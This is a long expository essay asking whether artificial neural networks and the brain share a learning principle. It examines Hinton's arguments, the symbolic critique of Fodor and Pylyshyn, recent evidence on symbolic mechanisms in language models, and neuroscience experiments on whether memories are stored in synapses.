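# Do artificial neural networks and the human brain share a computational principle? Hinton's case and the evidence

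## Artificial units, living neurons and the words needed to compare them

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections. A training procedure shows it examples and changes the strengths of its connections until its answers improve, so nobody has to write out the rules it should follow. Current systems learned to translate, label photographs and hold conversations this way. The design was loosely based on the brain, where nerve cells also affect one another through connections that strengthen or weaken with experience. Brains and networks may have little else in common, or they may learn by the same principle.

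Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known advocate of a shared principle, studied experimental psychology and artificial intelligence in Britain and became a professor at the University of Toronto. In 2024 he and the physicist John Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. But Nobel Prize Outreach's *Discoveries behind AI* (2024) quotes Hinton describing himself as someone who "would like to understand how the brain works".

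### The unit and the network

The building block of an artificial network is the unit. Many writers call it an "artificial neuron", which invites confusion, so it helps to keep "neuron" for the living cell. The idea dates from 1943, when the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a model of how brain cells cooperate. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes it, each cell in their model formed a weighted sum of on-or-off signals from other cells, and that sum fixed its own on-or-off output. Modern units do nearly the same thing with continuous numbers:

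output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each x is an incoming signal. Each w is a weight, the strength of the connection that carries the signal, and a negative weight makes the signal reduce the unit's activity. The bias b shifts the total up or down. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, point out that a bias is equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. With a bias of −0.5, the weighted inputs must add up to more than 0.5 before the total is positive.

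A unit with inputs 1, 0.5 and 2, weights 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5 computes the sum 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3. Changing only the second weight, from −1.2 to −2, lowers the sum to −0.1. The unit's output for each sum depends on f.

| Function f | Rule for a sum z | Output at z = 0.3 | Output at z = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 if z is above 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.57 | 0.48 |
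| Rectified linear | z if z is above 0, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The threshold version of f dates from 1943. The logistic curve is a smoothed threshold, and the rectified linear function was the most popular choice by the time of the review *Deep learning* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), because networks with many layers usually learn faster with it. All three functions have a step or a bend. If f were a straight line, any stack of units would reduce to one weighted sum, and the extra units would add nothing.

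In the simplest networks, units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output layer gives the answer. The units in the layers between are called hidden units because neither the data nor the desired answer specifies what they should do.

Hidden units let a network compute functions that a single threshold unit cannot. One example is the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 when both are on or both are off. To output 1 for either input alone, a single unit needs w₁ + b and w₂ + b both above zero. To output 0 when both are off, it needs b at or below zero. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must be above zero as well. The unit therefore also outputs 1 when both inputs are on, when it should output 0. A network with two hidden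 units can compute the function. One comes on when at least one input is on, the other only when both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert drew attention to limits of this sort in a 1969 book, and funding for neural networks became scarce for years afterwards. People could set up the hidden units for a problem this small by hand, but the field had no widely known way for a network to learn useful hidden units by itself.

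### How training changes the weights

Training requires an objective function, a single number that measures how well the network is doing. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between actual and desired output, added up over all output units and all examples, so lower is better. With the rectified linear function, the unit above outputs 0.3. If the desired output was 1, its error is ½ × 0.7² = 0.245.

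The gradient lists, for every weight, how the objective would change if that weight changed slightly. In this unit, changing a weight changes the output in proportion to the input on that connection. The gradient entries are −0.7, −0.35 and −1.4 for the three weights and −0.7 for the bias. All are negative, so raising any weight or the bias would reduce the error, and raising the third weight would reduce it fastest because the third input is largest. Gradient descent changes them all at once, each by a small multiple of its entry, in the direction that lowers the error. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights become 0.87, −1.165 and 0.44, and the bias becomes −0.43. The output rises from 0.3 to about 0.74, and the error drops from 0.245 to about 0.034.

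LeCun and colleagues compare the process to walking downhill in a landscape with one dimension for every weight, where height stands for average error. In practice, programmers estimate the slope from a handful of examples, take a step, and repeat with another handful. The gradient is harder to calculate in a network with hidden layers, because a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation, the algorithm that Rumelhart and colleagues made famous, computes the whole gradient by passing error information backwards through the layers.

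A low error on the training data proves little by itself, since a network could in principle just store the answers. Researchers therefore keep back a test set, examples not used in training, and measure generalisation, meaning performance on those examples. The 1986 paper gives a small example. It uses two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all, expressed as 104 facts such as "Colin has an aunt, and she is …". A network trained on 100 of the facts completed the other four correctly. Four is a very small number of test cases, and the hidden units are the more interesting result. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. After training, though, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family.

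### The living neuron

A neuron's parts follow roughly the same order as the terms of the equation. Signals arrive on the dendrites, fibres that branch out from the cell body. According to OpenStax's textbook chapter *How Neurons Communicate*, the inside of a resting neuron sits about 70 millivolts below the outside. Excitatory inputs push that voltage up and inhibitory inputs push it down. The effects add together at the axon hillock, where the cell body narrows into a long output fibre called the axon. If the voltage there reaches a threshold of about −55 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, in which the voltage shoots up to around +40 millivolts and drops back. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger push past the threshold does not produce a bigger one.

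If two excitatory inputs each add 10 millivolts and an inhibitory input subtracts 6, the voltage rises from −70 to −56 and the neuron does not fire. Without the inhibitory input, the voltage reaches −50 and the neuron fires. This neuron behaves almost like the 1943 threshold unit with a bias of −15 millivolts, although real cells add up their inputs less tidily.

The spike travels down the axon to its endings, where the neuron meets other neurons at synapses. Most synapses have a narrow gap between the two cells. The spike causes the first cell to release a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and opens channels in the second cell, shifting its voltage. This process takes about a millisecond. Synaptic strength is the size of that voltage shift, and it is the biological counterpart of a weight.

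The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than popular accounts suggest. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from a study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, re-examined that study and a second one of five female brains, and concluded that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. An old, round estimate of about ten thousand connections per neuron would put the total number of connections between roughly 600 trillion and a quadrillion. The largest language models can contain more than a trillion adjustable numbers, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024).

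Synapses are comparable to weights partly because their strength can change, and the change can last. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that bursts of electrical stimulation to fibres entering the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, strengthened the synapses there in anaesthetised rabbits. Bliss (2024) recalls in *Pursuing Synaptic Plasticity From Cortex to LTP in the Hippocampus* that he and Tony Gardner-Medwin found the same effect in awake rabbits, where it lasted for days. Neuroscientists call this strengthening long-term potentiation, and a lasting weakening long-term depression. Abraham, Bliss and colleagues (2024) report in *Long-term potentiation* that potentiation can last at least a year in rats. They also say most researchers now accept that both sides of the synapse contribute, since the sending cell can release more transmitter and the receiving cell can respond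 more strongly to it. The 1973 experiments produced potentiation with electrodes, and the papers left open whether an animal uses this ability in ordinary life.

What decides which synapses get stronger? The psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested an answer in 1949, well before anyone had seen potentiation. If one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, he proposed, the connection from the first to the second becomes more effective. Hebbian learning is the general name for rules of this kind, which strengthen a connection when the cells on both sides of it are active together. The simplest version fits on a line:

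change in weight = small constant × input activity × output activity

Hebb's wording also implies an order, because a cell that helps to fire another has to be active first. Some experiments support this order. Potentiation can follow when experimenters make the receiving cell fire 1 to 20 milliseconds after the sending cell, an interval given in *Ventral tegmental area dopamine projections to the hippocampus trigger long-term potentiation* (2024). With different timing, the same sort of pairing can weaken the synapse.

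Hebbian learning and gradient descent both adjust connections a little at a time, but they can change the same weight in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the unit's output was 0.3 and the input on its first connection was 1. The Hebbian rule has no term for the right answer, so with a constant of 0.1 it adds 0.03 to that connection's weight whatever the right answer was. If the right answer was 0, gradient descent with the same constant subtracts 0.03. The Academy's popular account of the prize obscures this difference by describing training in general as strengthening the links between nodes that are active together. That description fits Hopfield's 1982 network, which stored patterns by a Hebbian rule, but not networks trained by backpropagation.

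### What a brain and a network could have in common

A chip and a brain are made of different materials, so a claim that they share a principle must be about something other than the material. The vision scientist David Marr provided the standard way to specify what they might share. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information: the problem it solves and why that is the right problem, the procedure it uses, and the physical mechanism that carries out the procedure.

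His example was a supermarket cash register and a child doing sums on paper. Both solve the same problem, addition, and they may use the same procedure, starting with the rightmost digits and carrying whenever a column goes over nine. Physically they have nothing in common. If the child counted on her fingers instead, she and the register would share only the problem.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the others. He warned against inferring procedures from the behaviour of cells, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The levels are still connected, however, because a procedure that suits one kind of hardware may suit another badly. Marr noted that biological wiring is easy to add because it grows in three dimensions, while the wiring in conventional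 computers mostly lies flat.

Brains and artificial networks plainly differ in physical mechanism. At the level of the problem, the designers of a trained network wrote down its objective function, but nobody has a comparable formula for a brain, and whether one exists is an open question. Most of the dispute is about the procedure, and the claim that brains and networks share one has three versions. The weak version is that both learn by changing the strengths of connections, which would be true even if every synapse followed Hebb's rule. The middle version adds that the brain's changes roughly follow the gradient of some objective, by whatever means. The strong version is that the brain obtains this gradient by something close to backpropagation.

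One can hold the middle version and reject the strong one, and Rumelhart and colleagues leaned that way in their 1986 paper. They wrote that their procedure, as it stood, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", but they thought its results were a good reason to look for more biologically plausible ways of doing gradient descent.

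## Hinton's argument that the brain could not work any other way

In May 2019, at Google's developer conference, Google I/O, *Wired* editor in chief Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton why he had persisted with neural networks when others said nobody would be able to design computers that way. According to VoiceTube's captions of the interview, Hinton answered that it seemed to him "there's no other way the brain could work" and that it had to work by learning the strengths of connections. He said that anyone who wants a device to do something intelligent can either program it or let it learn, and since "we certainly weren't programmed", learning had to be the right way to go.

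Later in the conversation he added two more reasons, one from the existence of brains and one from the success of large networks. Written out, the whole case has five premises:

1. An intelligent device either follows a program that somebody wrote or has learned.
2. Nobody programmed people.
3. The brain learns by changing the strengths of its connections.
4. The brain is a neural network, and it is intelligent.
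5. Gradient descent from random starting weights works far better on billions of weights than most experts expected.

| Premises | What they support | Version of the shared principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | The brain gets its abilities by learning connection strengths | Weak |
| 4 | A machine built from similar parts can be intelligent | None, since this is about machines |
| 5 | The brain's changes probably follow a gradient | Middle |
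| None | The brain gets its gradient by something close to backpropagation | Strong |

### How far the premises reach

Premise 1 separates programming from learning too sharply, as Hinton's own work shows. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have built-in knowledge that a feature detector useful in one part of a picture is useful everywhere else. In 2019 Hinton was trying to build in a little more, so that a network could work out the position and orientation of an object's parts from those of the whole. Thompson asked how this differed from the old mistake of putting in rules by hand. "It is exactly that error," Hinton replied, and he joked that his long opposition to it entitled him to "a tiny bit of it". If a network can be partly designed and partly learned, a brain can be partly specified by genes and partly shaped by learning. Showing that the brain is not programmed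 doesn't establish how much the genome contributes, which has to be determined by experiment.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least support. Learning has to change something physical in the brain, but it doesn't follow that connection strength is what changes. In the interview Hinton treats this as what "people think", which was a fair report of the field. The potentiation experiments show that synapses can change lastingly, but not that those changes store what an animal has learned. Hinton has sometimes been blunter, as in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, where he describes how a cell weighs its incoming signals and then says, "That's all there is." At Google I/O he was more careful about the learning rule. He said there were probably many ways to learn connection strengths, and he was certain only of the weak version of the claim, that the brain uses one of them.

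Premise 4 is an existence proof. When Thompson remarked that Hinton kept predicting neural networks would win at everything, Hinton answered, "Well, we are neural nets, right? Anything we can do they can do." The idea had long sustained him. When he was 50, Hague reported in a Times Higher Education profile that Hinton thought existing algorithms would need millions of years to learn what a child learns in its first year, but saw the brain as proof that a system could work out from data what was going on in the world.

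The argument changes the meaning of "neural net" halfway through, from a network of living neurons to a network of artificial units. The proof carries over only if the units keep whatever makes intelligence possible in neurons. That was a serious gap in 1998. It matters less for machines now, because we can observe directly that artificial networks translate and reason, but it remains just as serious for the brain.

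Thompson asked Hinton whether he was 100% confident that a neural network could in theory recreate every human thought and emotion, once people understood how the brain works. "No, I'm a Bayesian," Hinton said, and he gave the much-quoted figure of 99.9%. As an example of the remaining doubt, he said that we might all be part of a big simulation. He gave no figure for the claim that the brain follows a gradient.

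Hinton had a different argument for the claim that the brain also follows the gradient of some objective. Gradient descent from a billion random weights worked, and it worked better as the networks grew. He said most people in conventional AI would have expected it to get stuck unless engineers first built in a lot of knowledge. He called its success "basically an empirical discovery", with some theory starting to catch up, and thought it made the claim about the brain "far more plausible". VentureBeat's report on the session, published the same day, joined this argument to the existence proof in a single quotation, which makes them look like one thought.

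Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a sense of how much the gradient argument can do:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The success of gradient descent at enormous scale is evidence that the brain follows a gradient. If the brain does, some form of gradient descent has to work at that scale, so the probability of this evidence is close to 1. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a sceptic would have given the evidence a 20% chance if brains learn in some other way. The evidence then multiplies the odds that the brain follows a gradient by five. Somebody who started at 10% rises to about 36%, and somebody who started at 1% rises to about 5%. "Far more plausible" is a fair description of both changes, although neither person ends up convinced.

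The argument removes one objection to the idea that brains follow a gradient, which was that the method looked unworkable for large systems. It does not answer the objection that a synapse has no obvious way of receiving its own entry in the gradient. Nor does it favour backpropagation over other ways of getting a gradient. Hinton left that open, and said that researchers still had to work out how the brain gets its gradient and which objective it follows.

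### The limits Hinton put on the claim

Hinton described the units as "very loosely" models of neurons. Thompson pressed him on this when they discussed feedback. Hinton wanted to add backward connections to his vision networks so that each layer could check whether it could reconstruct the layer below. Neuroscientists agree that when one visual area of the cortex connects to another there is a pathway back, but they disagree about whether it serves attention, learning, reconstruction or all three. Thompson asked whether it was cheating to pick one. Hinton answered that his work was "neuro inspired, not a neural model". He looked at the brain, saw that it worked, and took inspiration from it.

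Earlier in the same conversation, he had said the networks were "designed to be like how the brain works". Both descriptions can fit the same project, but they permit different conclusions. A machine that is only inspired by the brain may succeed for reasons unrelated to the brain. The looser the resemblance, the less Hinton can infer from the brain about what machines can do, or from the machines about the brain.

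Hinton also said he had "no objection" philosophically to a completely different way of achieving intelligence. Someone might start with logic, build a very powerful theorem prover, and then get it to see by reasoning about what is in front of it. He thought that approach could have won but happened not to. He added that the human brain is almost certainly not the most efficient computing machine possible.

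Hinton's claim that there is "no other way" therefore can't be about intelligence in general, but a weaker version holds for brains. Because brains have no programmer, there is good reason to think that much of what they can do comes from learning. This doesn't rule out learning through some change other than connection strength, because Hinton compared learning only with programming, not with other physical ways to learn.

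Hinton's certainty is not much evidence about the brain, because it can't have depended closely on results. In the 1990s, rival methods did slightly better than neural networks on the small data sets then available. Hinton and his colleagues blamed their algorithms and objective functions, and he suspected that using labelled data was the mistake. The main problem turned out to be scale. Because he was convinced that "something like this has to work", he saw each disappointment as a detail to fix, which was an excellent bet for machines. But by his own account he "never doubted", through good results and bad ones, that something had to learn the connection strengths.

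### Turing, holograms and the rivalry with symbols

Hinton credited the central idea to Alan Turing. By Hinton's account, Turing saw the brain as an unorganised device with random weights and thought reinforcement learning would change the connections. Turing wrote something close to this in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which suggests that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganized machine" and discusses educating such machines by rewards and punishments. Hinton's summary differs in its details from the account of Turing's ideas in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996).

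Turing's A-type machine was made of randomly connected two-state units with two inputs each. A unit went to 0 if both its inputs had been 1 a moment before, and otherwise to 1. His B-type machine added a switch to every connection, which a trainer could set either to reverse the signal or to disable the connection. Neither machine had weights, and Turing had no algorithm for setting the switches. The rewards and punishments belonged to a third design, the P-type, which worked from a table of rules rather than a network. The machine filled blanks in the table at random. A "pleasure" signal made these tentative entries permanent, and a "pain" signal erased them.

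Gradient descent requires weights that can be changed slightly. Copeland and Proudfoot contrast those small steps with the "savage all-or-nothing shift" of flipping a B-type switch, which provides no gradient to follow. Turing anticipated most of the weak version, the idea that training could organise a random network, but none of the middle version. His report also had little influence, since Frank Rosenblatt and the other early builders of neural networks seem not to have known of it. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network at MIT in 1954, and their network, unlike Turing's, had adjustable weights.

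Another early source of ideas was the hologram, which spreads information about each part of a scene over the whole plate. A memory that worked similarly would spread each item over many connections, and each connection would help store many items. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an eminent chemist who had switched to neural networks, was interested in holographic memories and did important work with David Willshaw on related kinds of memory. Hinton became Longuet-Higgins's graduate student in 1972. From the early 1980s, Hinton promoted a related idea, distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents a word and no single unit stands for it.

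Longuet-Higgins gave up on networks at about the time Hinton arrived. Terry Winograd's thesis, which described a program that could follow English instructions about coloured blocks, had helped persuade Longuet-Higgins that symbolic AI was the right approach. Symbolic AI builds intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules for rearranging them. Hinton remembers shouting matches. He repeatedly promised to switch to symbols if his networks weren't working in six months, but each time he needed six more.

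The other students' more specific complaint was that networks couldn't do recursion. A recursive procedure calls on itself partway through a job, and then has to pick up where it left off. In 1973 Hinton gave a talk about a network that could do this. It drew capital letters, and its instructions defined an I as a T with an extra stroke across the bottom. To draw an I, it had to interrupt that job, draw the T, and then return to add the stroke. The network stored the interrupted job in temporary connection strengths, which let it reuse the same units for the T. It worked, although Hinton had to specify what every group of units should do at every step, because he didn't yet know how to train hidden units. He thinks nobody in the audience understood why he had built it.

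### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument for symbols

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a much stronger version of the students' complaint against connectionism, the view that networks of simple units are good models of the mind. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. Somebody who learned English from a huge phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps of that sort, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animals don't either. An animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can presumably also learn to pick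 the one where the triangle is larger.

They explain this by saying that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, contain the same parts in a different arrangement. A mind that has the parts and can arrange them can think both thoughts. In the networks of the time, one unit or pattern might stand for John loving the girl and another for the girl loving John, and nothing ensured that a network with the first also had the second. They cite a 1987 proposal by Hinton in which a single feature stands for a person together with a role, such as John as the one who loves. That feature is no more closely connected to John as the one who is loved than to a feature like "has a handle".

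The same problem arises in reasoning. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A network could be able to make one of these inferences but not the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought. Like Hinton, they argued by elimination. They favoured the explanation that thoughts have parts because there "don't seem to be any others on offer". The strength of both arguments therefore depends on how thorough the search for alternatives was.

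Fodor and Pylyshyn also answered the argument that "we are neural nets". A VAX, a common computer of the period, is physically a network too. Excitation passes through it and flips elements that behave roughly like threshold units, but at the level where it handles information it is an ordinary symbol-processing machine. Knowing how neurons work therefore reveals little about how thinking is organised, which is close to Marr's warning about levels. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to using networks to explain how the brain implements a symbol system. On that reading, the weak version, and even the strong one, could be true while thought still worked by manipulating symbols.

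They disagree with Hinton about what happens between input and output. Hinton told Thompson that machine translation once seemed naturally suited to symbol manipulation, because a string of symbols goes in and another comes out. In between, he said, the symbols turn into "great big vectors", meaning long lists of numbers, which interact and then turn back into symbols. He admitted that in 2012 he would not have believed networks could translate between many languages within five years.

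### What networks have learned since

In an early reply, *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) denied that connectionists had given up on structure. It pointed to numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Designers built in the structure in most of those attempts, and it is more telling when structure appears without being designed.

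Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbolic processing inside Llama3-70B, a language model whose weights are public. Suppose the model has to continue the text "cat, cup, cat; moon, shoe, moon; fork, leaf". The right answer is "fork", because the third word in each triple repeats the first, whatever the words are. They found a mechanism with three stages. Components in the early layers replace the words with abstract variables based on how the words relate to one another, so each triple becomes something like A, B, A. Components in the middle layers predict the next variable, which is A. Components in later layers look up the word that A stands for in the current triple.

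A related study, *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), examined a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer had learned to follow assignments such as "x is 4, y is x" and give the value of y, although it had no built-in symbolic operations. Through training, it had come to use the stream of numbers passed between its layers as a kind of addressable memory.

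These results partly support both sides. Hinton was right that adjusting connection strengths is enough, without anyone building in symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also partly right, since the networks seem to reason abstractly using variables that can take different values. Hinton's contrast between vectors and symbols looks less sharp than it did in 2019, because some of the vectors function as symbols.

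Researchers still dispute whether this answers the 1988 challenge. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network specifically to combine familiar pieces in new ways, and presented it as matching human systematicity. When Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), it struggled to learn rules even slightly outside the range of its training data. On the other side, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) says the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever and notes that people are imperfectly systematic too. People use shortcuts that depart from the symbolic ideal, and networks trained for the task capture the variety in human answers better than purely symbolic models do.

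Part of the dispute is about what standard networks have to meet. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) emphasises that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerned the representations inside the system, so good answers alone can't meet it. They also wanted systematicity to follow from the kind of system a mind is, with no gaps. The newest evidence suggests that networks don't work that way. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that networks trained from scratch on abstract sequences developed symbolic mechanisms when the training data were diverse enough, and that differences in architecture had no effect. A network trained on less diverse data can therefore still have the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about.

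The networks acquire systematicity from varied experience. This counts against them as models of the brain if human systematicity is guaranteed, but it is what a good model should do if children acquire it the same way. Evidence from machines can't settle how humans acquire it, but it has removed the strongest reason for thinking that a brain that only learns connection strengths could never handle structured thought.

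### The objection that brains do not compute

A more radical objection rejects the assumption, which Hinton shares with Fodor and Pylyshyn, that brains compute. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2 December 2026), the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debate whether "computation" is the right word for what brains do.

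One version of the objection comes from the neuroscientist Romain Brette. Wang (2026) reviews his 2026 book in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"). McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network of on-or-off cells can carry out any logical operation, but only if somebody sets the connections correctly. In a computer model, a person fixes these settings, called parameters, before the run. Brette argues that synaptic strengths in a brain change constantly by themselves, with no outside user to set them. Evolution isn't such a user, since it has no goals and the genome doesn't specify synaptic strengths.

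Hinton could accept nearly all of this. It argues at greater length for his own premise that nobody programmed people. A network's weights also change by a rule during training, without anyone setting them one by one. The objection is stronger against the middle version, because engineers choose a network's objective and nobody chose one for the brain. Still, a process can follow a slope without anyone intending it, as a river does when it flows downhill.

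Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is not a computer. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs their argument in order to defend the computational view against it. In his reconstruction, people cope with some complex systems that no computer can adequately model, and if brains were computers, they could cope with those systems only by modelling them. The last premise is doubtful, because a computer-controlled stabiliser can keep a ship level in a rough sea by correcting each roll as it comes, without predicting the waves.

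Hinton's case depends a good deal on its wording. The weak version could be true whether or not we call learning a computation, and so could the middle version, because a physical process might follow a gradient without representing it anywhere. Hinton made a stronger claim in 2019 when he said that the brain "is computing the gradient of some objective function".

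## Whether learning is stored in connections, and how much comes from the genome

Even the weak version of the shared principle depends on Hinton's premises that the brain learns by changing the strengths of its connections and that nobody programmed people. Hinton uses the second premise to make a broader claim, that people get their abilities from experience. That claim doesn't hold for every animal, since a foal can walk within hours of birth.

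### Labelling the cells of a memory

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram, an idea the zoologist Richard Semon proposed more than a century ago. Since 2012 they have been able to label an engram's cells and switch them on with light. The method relies on genes such as c-fos and Arc, which a neuron turns on after it has been active. Researchers join the control region of one of these genes to the gene for a light-sensitive channel, and a virus carries the combined DNA into the brain. A drug in the animal's food keeps the system off. In *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear* (2022), mice came off the drug, spent an hour on an experience such as meeting a female, and then went back on it. The cells that were active during that hour made the channel, so light from an implanted fibre could activate them later.

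In the first experiment of this kind, Liu and colleagues labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, while mice learned to fear a chamber. Activating these cells with light was later enough to make the mice freeze, as frightened mice do. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) reviews later experiments. Denny and colleagues silenced the labelled cells during recall, and the mice showed less fear. Guskjolen and colleagues labelled cells in infant mice and stimulated them when the mice were adults, and the mice recovered a memory they had lost.

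These experiments identify cells that matter to a memory but reveal little about what changed in those cells. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* points out that the light activates whole cells rather than chosen synapses. The labelled cells might also just trigger recall in other cells that hold the information.

In 2015, Ryan and colleagues reported a result that is hard to explain on the synaptic view. They gave mice a drug that blocks protein synthesis just after the mice had learned to fear a chamber. The mice became amnesic, and the potentiation that learning had produced at synapses onto dentate gyrus cells disappeared. Yet shining light on the labelled cells still brought the fear back. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, count this as evidence that memories can survive inside cells. Susumu Tonegawa,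 whose laboratory did the work, instead thinks that the memory is a new pattern of which cells connect to which, created by learning, and that potentiation only makes it easier to retrieve. Nobody has explained how new connections would survive the drug, and it is uncertain how completely the drug worked.

Hinton could accept Tonegawa's explanation. In an artificial network, a missing connection is equivalent to a weight of zero, so growing a connection is one way to change a weight.

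### Erasing and restoring a fear memory

Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, tested synapses more directly. Rats readily learn to fear a tone that comes with a foot shock, and the experimenters replaced the tone with light. They put a light-sensitive channel into cells in two auditory areas that send nerve fibres to the amygdala, a region essential for this kind of fear. Light from an optical fibre just above the amygdala then activated those incoming nerve fibres. They measured fear by how much a rat cut back on pressing a lever for a reward.

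The light had no effect on its own, but after the experimenters had paired it with shocks, the rats pressed the lever much less whenever it came on. This was because the pairing had strengthened the synapses at these inputs. In brain slices, a standard index of synaptic strength was 4.4 in rats that had received light and shock together, compared with 2.1 in rats that had received them at unrelated times.

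Next, the experimenters gave twelve trained rats 900 pulses of light at one per second, a pattern that weakens synapses. A day later the fear was gone. They then gave five bursts of 100 pulses at 100 per second, a pattern that strengthens synapses, and the fear was back by the following day. They repeated both steps with the same results. Rats that had never had the light paired with a shock showed no fear after the bursts, so the bursts did not make just any input frightening.

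*Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* (2021) extends this to fear of a real tone. Weakening the relevant synapses a day after training suppressed the fear for up to two weeks, and strengthening them restored it. The mice's fear of the place where they had been trained was unaffected.

*Neural ensembles* (2024) calls the 2014 experiment the "ultimate proof" that synaptic change causes memory, which is too strong. As Abraham and colleagues note, the critical change might have been elsewhere, and weakening the pathway might only have blocked access to it. The rats' fear could also fade for other reasons. When the experimenters kept giving the light without a shock until the rats stopped reacting, the strengthening bursts failed to bring the fear back.

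Later experiments have been more selective. One group erased a motor skill by weakening only the synapses that had strengthened while the animal learned it. Another studied two fear memories that shared many cells in the amygdala, and could weaken or strengthen one memory's synapses without affecting the other memory. The second result is hard to explain if each cell stores its memories as a single change to the whole cell, because changing the shared cells would then have weakened or strengthened both memories together.

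Martin, Grimwood and Morris proposed four tests for the synaptic view in 2000, and the review by Abraham and colleagues uses them to sort the evidence.

| If synapses store memories | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Learning should change synaptic strengths measurably | Found after many forms of learning |
| Preventing the changes should prevent learning | By far the largest body of evidence, mostly from drugs and genetic alterations |
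| Undoing the changes should remove the memory | Found for several kinds of memory, including fears and motor skills |
| Making the same changes in an untrained animal should create the memory | Very little; the closest attempt restored a memory that the rats had already formed |

Passing the last test would nearly settle the matter, but the experimenter would have to know which synapses to change and by how much, and nobody knows that for most memories.

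### Gallistel's case for a store inside the cell

The cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel thinks these experimenters are looking for the wrong thing in the wrong place. *The physical basis of memory* (Gallistel, 2021) starts from the premise that the function of memory is to carry facts forward in time so that later computations can use them. An association between two things is not a fact about them. If a brain holds only a link between JA and BP, it can't work out whether JA is a town near BP or a solvent for it. It could infer a lot, however, from the fact that JA is BP's former wife.

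His main example is the desert ant. On a foraging trip, which can cover more than 1,200 metres, the ant counts its steps, takes its direction from the sun and keeps a running total of its displacement from the nest. Suppose it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. The nest is now 50 metres away, about 37 degrees west of due south, and the ant can head straight for it. If it has found food there, it also stores that total as the food's location.

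An ant's brain therefore needs a way to hold a number steady and add to it. Neuroscientists have never specified how synaptic strengths would encode a distance, and Gallistel thinks they avoid the question. In Nautilus, he contrasts the synaptic account with a computer, which stores numbers in addressable rows of tiny switches and does not rewire itself to learn a fact. He expects the brain's version of those switches to be molecules inside neurons.

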